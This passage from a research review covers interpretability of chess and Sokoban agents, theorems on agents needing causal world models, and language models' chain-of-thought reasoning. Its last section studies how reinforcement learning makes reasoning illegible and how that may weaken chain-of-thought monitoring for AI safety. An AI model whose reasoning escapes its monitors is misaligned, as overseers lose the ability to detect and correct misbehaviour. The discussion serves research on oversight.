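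The researchers applied selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required that, after the correct first move, the network give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%, so it could follow the rest of the winning line. The forgotten moves are mostly bold. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

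Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers conclude that look-ahead works normally and that something later overrides it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention module, so the final MLP alone made the answer wrong.

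Look-ahead may not have produced the right answer in all these cases. The early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten moves are captures, so some layers may have ranked the right move first without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the link from the third move to the first removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of the puzzles, and also cutting a similar link in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting only the most heavily used other link in the first head did so in 5.8%. These are minimum estimates because the information can take other routes, but the source of the earlier answer remains uncertain in many puzzles.

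Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The researchers ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the first position the higher chance of winning. However, its average estimate of winning was only 21.6% at the start of the puzzle, and rose to 75.6% after the correct move. The two outputs were therefore consistent, since neither favoured the winning line until that line had begun.

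### A preference for safe moves

To see what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer favours. For every legal move, they calculated how much it would change one of Stockfish's scores, such as the one for king safety. They then averaged these changes using the layer's move probabilities:

Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub>

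Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub> is the move's effect on the concept. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, the result is 7 − 6 = +1. The early and middle layers favoured creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

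The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations would increase this concern about the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations the opposite way after layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same push solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

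However, with the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Going by the reported percentages, these are nearly half of the 519 gains, so the push must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. It makes bold moves more likely, and in puzzles the bold move is usually right. The experiment shows that caution causes many of the failures, but not that the network had already found the solution each time. Lin and colleagues also attributed the missed checkmate in another version of Leela to defensive concerns, which looks like the same problem.

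Leela's training procedure would have taught the network to prefer the correct move over a cautious one in the forgotten puzzles if such positions had come up, but they are probably too rare. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had generated the training targets on each of these puzzles, and it visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. The late layers seem to have learned a rule that works in most games and to apply it in positions where it fails.

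The rule is useful on the whole, or at least it comes with other rules that are. By the standard rating formula, the final output would score about 97% in games against layer 13. Search also corrects most of the damage. The next table shows how often the whole program plays the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, by the number of positions it may examine and the layer whose move preferences guide it.

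| Positions examined | Guided by the final output | Guided by layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

This comparison favours layer 13, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final output gets it wrong. On the puzzles the final output solves, layer 13 alone finds the right move 76.7% of the time.

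### From an algorithm to a prediction

Nearly a quarter of the forgotten puzzles, about 2,000, are checkmates two moves away. Leela misses them even though it looks ahead, because look-ahead is only one influence on a move's score. Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead might reasonably, but wrongly, predict that it would never miss one. Patching and cutting links show that an algorithm affects the output, but not that it will outweigh everything else.

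Nanda and colleagues had much better grounds for predicting what their modular addition network would do, because they had shown that the parts their explanation left out were mostly noise. In Leela, the part that look-ahead doesn't explain contains much of what makes it a strong player. Anyone who finds an algorithm in an agent should therefore check how much the rest of the network matters before predicting behaviour from it. That check should include cases where the algorithm and the agent's usual habits favour different actions. Jenner and colleagues selected solved puzzles, which suited their aim of showing that look-ahead exists but removed the cases that would have exposed this problem.

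It is also risky to infer from a wrong move that the network can't find the right one, since a small push or a short search often brings it out. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models. When a prompt includes false examples, researchers can still read the correct answer in the middle layers, but a wrong one then replaces it. They established the cause of forgotten puzzles in only one chess network, although four other versions of Leela forget puzzles too. It is unknown how common such overrides are in other kinds of agent.

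### How a Sokoban agent builds a plan

Leela learned from the results of searches, so it had something to imitate. Sokoban is a purer test of whether planning can arise from rewards alone. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied a type of agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it has a memory, and it learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of what its actions would do and no built-in procedure for searching through them. Guez and colleagues had found that such agents play Sokoban well and do better with extra time to compute. A planner would behave like this, but so might an agent with a large stock of complicated habits.

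The agent's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 activations for each of the 64 squares, and the agent updates this memory three times before every action. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about a square from the activations there: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes that received only the board itself. The researchers drew the answers as arrows, which usually formed connected routes that led the boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing.

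The agent built its routes over several updates, extending several at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the arrows first traced a direct but blocked route, then changed to a longer one. In another, the agent switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition requires. This part of their evidence consists of examples, so it is less informative about how often the agent revises a plan or how it decides to.

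*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the planning mechanism in a recurrent network that also learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network stores future moves in sets of activations called path channels. The weights that connect these channels encode how each action changes a position. For example, if the plan is to push a box right from one square, the weights can activate "right" on the next square as well. Other weights extend the plan backward from the target.

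Suppose a box is eight squares from its target and each update adds one square to each end of the route. The two ends meet after four updates, whereas a route growing only from the box would need eight. If the route runs into an obstacle, the network places negative values there. These spread back along the route and cancel its last few steps, which lets another route develop from an earlier square. In a search program, this would be called backtracking. The weights thus contain part of a model of the game, even though nobody programmed one in.

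This also explains why extra time helps. A long route needs many updates, and a blocked one needs still more. If the agent moves before the routes are complete, it may make a push that it can't undo. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 additional updates. Over those updates, the probes' readings predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. That alone could mean that the agent was settling on a plan rather than improving it. But during training, the agent developed the representations that the probes read together with the ability to solve more levels when given extra time, which supports the idea that it uses the time to plan.

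### Changing the plan

If the arrows are the agent's plan, changing them should change what it does. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route. Until the agent moved onto the long route or pushed a box onto it, they also added the direction for doing so. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

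| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent had to finish the whole level after the change, so these results are stronger evidence than a shift in the probability of one move. Probe readings during the interventions also showed a new connected route, including squares that the researchers hadn't touched. The random directions worked surprisingly often in some cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent less likely to take it. Success rates varied widely between random directions.

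By Bush and colleagues' definition, the Sokoban agent plans. The evidence that Leela plans is less complete, because it is still unclear how it compares different lines of play. Leela's network also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep working on a hard position unless an outside program runs it again. The Sokoban agent can keep revising its plan by updating its memory.

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well because each push affects only nearby squares and the agent's memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a different design. They say it is still an open question whether an agent with a general design can learn to plan in an environment without such convenient features.

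### The comparison with human planning

People look ahead in chess too, and they judge many quiet positions without calculating. A human player may also reject a queen sacrifice because giving up the queen is usually bad. To that extent, Leela's mixture of look-ahead and habit resembles human play. But none of these five studies tested people, so they can't show whether a human player who misses a sacrifice found it and then rejected it, as seems to happen in some of Leela's layers, or never considered it.

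Lichess puzzles allow one indirect comparison between people and Leela. Lichess rates the difficulty of its puzzles by how people do on them, and Sandmann and colleagues found that every layer of Leela solved fewer puzzles as the ratings rose. People and the network therefore tend to have trouble with the same puzzles. This is only weak evidence that they use similar methods, because a long line with an unusual first move would be difficult for almost any player or program.

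The Sokoban agent's way of working from both ends also has a human parallel, since people sometimes solve a maze by starting at the exit. Extending several routes at once seems less human, because people can hold so little in working memory, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it by giving people the same levels and recording where they look and how long they wait before the first push. If people usually follow one route to its end before considering another, their eye movements should show it. In a similar experiment, chess players could work on the forgotten puzzles and name each move they consider, including the ones they reject.

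## Whether agents build causal models, and of what kind

The Sokoban agent's weights contain part of a world model, meaning information sufficient to work out the effects of actions. A causal model must also predict correctly when something other than the agent changes the environment, such as by adding a wall or making a box too heavy to push.

### Seeing and doing

A barometer helps to predict rain, but moving its needle doesn't cause rain. Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days and the barometer always reads it correctly. Rain falls on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of rain at 80%. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer carries any information about the pressure, and the chance of rain is the average over all days:

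0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Researchers write the first quantity as P(rain | needle low) and the second as P(rain | do(needle low)), where "do" marks an intervention. To forecast the weather from past readings, a system needs only the first. No number of records of the needle and the rain can supply the second, because the same records would fit equally well with a world in which the needle causes rain.

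The same problem arises in less obvious cases. Lange and Kording mention that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude affects both the time and the grade, so struggling students shouldn't conclude that working less would help them. Settling such questions takes either prior knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. An agent that acts has an advantage because it can push the needle and see whether rain follows, but it can learn this way only about things it can affect.

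### What coping with change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model if it copes well with enough changes to its environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. In the barometer example, one arrow runs from pressure to the needle and another from pressure to rain.

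The agent makes a single decision, and a known utility function scores the result. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that help determine the score, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

Something outside the agent then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or by applying a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows what kind of change has happened but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible one, must stay below some limit δ after every such change.

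If δ is zero, the agent's policy determines the whole diagram and its probabilities, for every variable that affects the score. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the results but never their average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

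The proof works by finding the point at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella without seeing the barometer. The umbrella gains 3 points in rain and costs 1 point on a dry day. The agent knows that with probability *q* someone will force the needle down, and that otherwise someone will somehow guarantee dry weather. If *p* is the chance of rain when someone forces the needle down, the umbrella's average advantage is

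*q*(3*p* − (1 − *p*)) − (1 − *q*) = 4*pq* − 1

The agent should therefore start taking the umbrella when *q* reaches 1/(4*p*). The true value of *p* is 0.31, so the switch should come at about 0.81. An agent that mistook prediction for causation would use 0.80 instead and switch at 0.31. At *q* = 0.5 it would take the umbrella and lose 0.38 points on average. An agent with almost no regret can't make this mistake, so an observer can raise *q*, watch for the switch and calculate *p*. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 points, the switch can come between 0.73 and 0.89, and the observer's estimate of *p* will be between 0.28 and 0.34.

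Forcing the needle up instead would give the same *p*, which shows that the needle doesn't affect rain. The full proof repeats this for one variable after another, working backwards from those that affect the score directly.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need the same knowledge. But the theorem covers only agents that make good decisions after every change in a very large set, which is more than anyone expects of a doctor. An agent that handles fewer changes may need only part of the causal model.

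The theorem also leaves out chess and Sokoban agents, because it assumes that an agent's actions don't change the parts of the environment that determine its reward, and these agents' moves change the board, which determines theirs. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption is mainly there to simplify the proof.

### What reaching many goals requires

A later theorem does cover agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A single Sokoban level breaks this last condition, since a box pushed into a corner stays there.

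The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in order, such as getting to the kitchen at some point and then immediately switching on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate, not an average loss of points.

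Let *P* be the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The theorem states that an observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in line with δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this rate has the robot press either a red or a blue button before it tries the door. The robot then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times.

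| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches to red at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. This happens to be exact, but the robot would have switched at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so the goal has a depth of 21 and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

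The guarantee improves with more pushes because the share of successes varies less over a hundred attempts than over ten. These are the largest possible errors for the same door:

| Pushes | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must therefore have an accurate model, provided it maintains that rate on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound on the model's error at depth 201 is about 0.003 even with δ = 0, so the agent may act as if the transition never happens.

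Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. If a goal requires the right result immediately after one action, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce it. A robot that knows pushing a door works better than kicking it will choose correctly whether the chances of success are 70% and 50% or 7% and 5%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't learn anything about the size of any transition probability from even a perfect agent of this kind.

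They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200, then levelled off. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered much of the environment.

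However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its behaviour, but not that an agent built without this design would learn one. The method would also be difficult to scale up, because the observer must question the agent about every combination of state, action and outcome, and even this small environment has 2,000 of them.

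### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern the information a policy contains. Richens and colleagues say that theirs doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out from the table that the door opens 70% of the time, although no entry in it is a prediction about the door.

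The theorems also don't show which variables the agent itself uses. The observer decides what counts as a state and writes the goals in those terms, so the extracted model always uses the observer's variables. Two equally successful agents would yield much the same probabilities even if one used human concepts and the other used concepts that no person has. For example, a grandmaster's concepts and AlphaZero's could differ but support the same knowledge of what follows from a move.

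The 2025 theorem also does not guarantee a complete causal model. Suppose the needle and the weather both change in a single time step. To reach its goals, an agent needs to know only how often each combination of the two follows its actions, and these frequencies may not show whether one affects the other. That causal knowledge matters if something else starts moving the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

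The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised one objection in 1991, long before the theorems. He argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can keep looking at its surroundings instead of representing them. Richens and colleagues reply that such an agent can't succeed at a wide range of long goals. Their reply is convincing where the agent has to commit in advance, as the robot does when it presses a button. A robot that could try the door a hundred times first would need to be able to learn, but it wouldn't need to know the probability beforehand.

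An earlier result of this kind drew a different objection. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". John Wentworth later pointed out that the "model" in their proof could be trivial, such as a policy that takes the same action in every state. Both newer papers accept this criticism and claim to avoid it. They seem to succeed, because a robot that always pressed the blue button would do badly at the door task when *k* was high.

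The assumption that the agent sees everything is a more serious restriction, since few real agents do. *General agents contain world models* left open the case of agents that see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that these agents also contain world models, even when outcomes are partly random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for similar theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty. Such results can show that more kinds of agents must have a model, but a theorem about behaviour alone can't show what form the model takes inside a network.

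When researchers flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match. Richens and Everitt took this as a sign that the network has something much like a causal model. Richens and colleagues later warned that this kind of evidence risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning seems too strong for Othello-GPT, since its predictions could have stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show what the network would predict if a rule of the game changed.

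### Good routes from a wrong map

A network can do well on ordinary tests while its model of the environment is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to continue routes they had constructed between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The networks could find a valid route between two intersections, usually the shortest. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' outputs implied, it looked little like Manhattan and contained impossible streets.

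One of their tests compares two routes that end in different places. Suppose a driver could turn left after the first route but not after the second. A network with a coherent map should give the left turn a probability above a small threshold, such as 1%, after the first route and below that threshold after the second. The score is the share of such cases the network gets right. A network can fail many of these comparisons and still complete most journeys, probably because the usual routes seldom depend on the turns it gets wrong.

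This finding is consistent with the theorem about goals. A street either allows a move or doesn't, so *P* is 1 or 0 and the formula gives an error of zero, which means an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have an exact map. The taxi networks only had to continue ordinary routes, which is much less demanding than pursuing every compound goal up to some depth.

Later work suggests that part of the failure came from the networks' design and the way the test worked. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers instead of 12 and reports that the extra depth improved results substantially, while wider layers hardly helped. A network must track its position throughout a journey, and depth is known to help transformers with such tasks. The paper also changed the test so that no journey required planning further ahead than the training routes did,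 because a network that got lost on a long journey might produce a turn that doesn't exist even if its map was right.

These are good reasons not to treat the original result as a fixed limit of transformers. Researchers were still studying the problem in April 2026, when *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the same taxi benchmark. It trained 12-layer networks and recommended the benchmark for exposing broken connections between streets that next-step tests alone would miss.

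### A test of what a network learns easily

Planetary orbits show the gap between predicting and explaining more clearly. Johannes Kepler described the planets' elliptical paths decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, *F* = *GMm*/*r*², where *M* and *m* are the masses of the star and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Both accounts can predict where an undisturbed planet will be next month. Newton's can also predict the effect of a change that never appears in records of undisturbed orbits, such as a sudden doubling of the star's mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then move onto an ellipse whose longest diameter was two thirds of the old orbit's diameter, and its year would shrink to about 38% of its former length.

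In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on orbits learned to predict them without recovering Newton's law. A foundation model is a network that learns from a large body of data and that people can then adapt to other tasks. The researchers couldn't compare one directly with a physical theory, because its activations don't come labelled as masses or forces. They therefore tested its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn when the data allow several. The test has five steps:

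1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, which specifies the states that matter, such as the positions and masses of a planet and its star.
2. They make up a small dataset whose answers are consistent with that world model.
3. They fit the network to this dataset.
4. They see what answers the fitted network gives for new inputs.
5. They repeat this with many small datasets and compare the functions the network learns with those the world model allows.

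In the taxi example, suppose the small dataset has two routes that end at corner A, both labelled 1, and two that end at corner B, both labelled 0. The routes to A happen to end with a left turn, and the routes to B with a right turn. The researchers then present a new route that reaches A by a right turn. A network that uses the map to learn the labels will answer 1, while one that relies on the last turn will answer 0. Both approaches fit the original four examples, so only the new route distinguishes them. Because a single answer could be luck, the researchers repeat the test with many datasets.

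This test requires a guess about which world model to look for but, unlike a linear probe, doesn't require one about how the network stores a state. A network that fails the test for Newton's mechanics might have learned another description of orbits that works as well for its training task. Failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a network may contain it and still learn another pattern more easily from a few examples. But the result makes it risky to use such a network for questions about forces just because it predicts orbits well.

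### Rough models that people can share

Lange and Kording argue that people's causal models are incomplete and approximate because their purpose is to guide action. A person who flips a light switch expects the light to come on and can usually ignore the wiring. People also see causes where there are none, perhaps because a simple causal story gives them a basis for action. On this view, researchers should care less about proving that a learner can identify the true causal model and more about whether its model is good enough for the task.

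This is a fair criticism of treating a complete causal diagram as the standard for intelligence, but the theorem about goals also allows rough models. For the stiff door and goals of depth 5, the theorem's bound allows an error of 0.32 even when δ = 0. An agent that mostly pursues short goals, as people often do, may therefore need only very rough probability estimates.

People can also quickly build a causal model of something they have never seen. Someone who knows what happens when a cup tips over can guess what a bowl will do, because the two have similar shapes and uses. Lange and Kording say that the standard formal framework for causality handles such analogies awkwardly at best. Richens and Everitt's theorem has a similar limitation, since it takes the list of variables as given. It establishes what an agent must know about those variables, but not how an agent might recognise that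 a new object belongs with familiar ones.

People learn many of their causal models from others, by watching demonstrations, asking for explanations and trying to work out what someone else intended. Children also test their own guesses through play. An agent that learns by self-play can intervene freely, but no teacher tells it which of the many differences between two positions matter.

Unlike agents that learn by acting, language models learn from text that is full of causal explanations but contains no actions of their own. Richens and Everitt note that these models score very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about whether they reason causally to do it. A model could learn from its training text that barometers don't cause rain, yet be unable to work out the same thing for an instrument nobody has written about.

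### Which differences have been established

The taxi and orbit studies show that a network can predict accurately with a wrong or missing model of how its environment works. Both studies compare the networks with the real streets and the real law of gravity, not with people, so they don't show a difference between networks and people. People who find their way around Manhattan every day might also draw a poor map of it, and astronomers predicted orbits successfully for generations without Newton's law.

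These networks also learned from fixed sequences and never chose an action to see what would happen, so they are weak evidence about agents such as the Sokoban player, which learned from the results of its own moves. That agent's ordinary games can't show whether it would cope if someone told it that boxes now slide two squares.

Agents without human limits on attention may use more variables than people do, or may not need the idea of a single main cause, but both claims are still conjecture. It's reasonable to expect the differences in working memory and teaching to matter, but different circumstances can lead to similar methods, as they did for the dot-watching agents.

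Following the umbrella example, one way to compare people and agents would be to give them the same unfamiliar game, announce various mixtures of changes to it, and record when each player switches from one choice to another. Different switching points would show that the players have different models of what causes what. If the points matched, researchers would still have to look inside the agent to learn whether it used the same variables a person would.

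## Reading an agent's reasoning in its own words

Researchers have to infer AlphaZero's reasons from its activations, but a language model can write pages of reasoning before it answers. Most of this text, called its chain of thought, is in ordinary language that people can read without training a probe.

The text is also part of the computation. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces the next token (a word or part of a word). If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back in at the first layer and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that hard tasks therefore force language models to put some of their reasoning into text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that reading this text can reveal misbehaviour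 far better than watching only actions and outputs. However, the reasoning doesn't have to be written in plain English.

### Reward for the answer alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started with a model that had learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, regardless of what the reasoning said or how it was written.

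The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt's reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with the others:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of sixteen attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one a score of −0.58. Training then makes all the tokens in a correct attempt more likely, including any that contributed nothing. An attempt in clear English and one that switches to Chinese halfway through get the same score if both reach the right answer.

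Training penalized the model only lightly for moving away from its starting policy, so the penalty may have done little to keep the text ordinary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the penalty's weight β as 0.001. The researchers also replaced the policy used for comparison with the latest one every 400 steps, so the text could keep drifting throughout the 10,400 steps of training.

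The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its original training text. In other ways the model sounded more like a person, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. Its use of "wait" surged after step 8,000, perhaps partly because the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about that point. Reward seems to have strengthened useful habits that the model had learned from human text, without preserving the conventions that make such text easy to follow.

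For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

They tested the effect of this reward by training a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with the reward did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at coding. Consistent language is only a narrow kind of readability, though, since a meaningless string of English words would earn the full reward.

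Teaching the conversational style caused a larger drop in performance at first. An early version of R1 scored 59.0% on the competition where R1-Zero had scored 77.9%, although further training raised its score to 79.8%. On a Chinese mathematics competition, the final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, at 78.8% compared with 88.1%. The two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute that gap to readability.

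### "Vantage", "disclaim" and "marinade"

Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings are a harder problem than mixed languages, which are easy to notice and can be translated. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI described such words in OpenAI's reasoning models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand") (Techno 之王, 2026) recounts a podcast interview about these words with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, who has read many of the models' chains of thought.

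Schoen's examples include "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade", all of which became much more common during training than they are in normal English. He estimates that their meaning is close to the usual one about a third of the time and too vague to determine otherwise. In one case, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on solving it. "Craft" is easier to interpret, because it often appears where the model moves from working on a problem to writing its answer.

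Schoen thinks the words are a kind of shorthand, like hurried notes on a phone, which developed because nothing required the text to follow standard English. They could also be meaningless. Training reinforces every token in a successful attempt, so the model could learn to repeat a useless word that happened to appear in many successful attempts. A third possibility is that the model consistently uses a word to mean something people have no term for.

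These explanations predict different results if researchers edit the text. If a word is shorthand, replacing it with the right plain phrase should leave the answer unchanged. If it is residue, deleting it should leave the answer unchanged. If it has a private meaning that matters to the answer, deleting it should make the answer worse, and no plain phrase should fully replace it. Schoen's estimate is one reader's judgement of how often he could understand the words, so it can't show which explanation is right. Korbak says it is unclear how much such words interfere with monitoring.

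### Three tests of written reasoning

Researchers need separate tests for whether people can follow a chain of thought, whether it matches the computation that produced the answer, and whether the answer depends on it. A chain of thought can be readable without matching the computation, and the answer can depend on one that is unreadable.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a five-point scale for legibility. A confused or mistaken argument can still get a high score if a person can follow it. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text includes every important step. Reasoning in a language the user can't read may therefore have low legibility but perfect coverage. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead ask whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning,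 which matters when a cheap model has to monitor an expensive one.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) measured how legible the reasoning of 14 models was. R1, R1-Zero and another model, QwQ, often produced random words and nonsensical phrases in their reasoning, then returned to coherent language in their final answers. Claude models were more legible. The reasoning usually began clearly and deteriorated later, and it was less legible on harder questions. Jose attributes the illegibility to reinforcement learning, because the model that R1 and R1-Zero were trained from almost never wrote this way.

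But the figures for R1 may be too high. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of R1 on difficult science questions and changed only the company that ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. In a comment on the post, another researcher also said they had trouble reproducing the result. The software that ran R1 may therefore have caused much of the nonsense in its text.

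Training settings also affect how legible the reasoning is. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small models on mathematics at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its next token. Models trained at high temperatures often produced nonsensical tokens alongside accurate answers, so illegible text is not a sure sign of advanced or alien reasoning.

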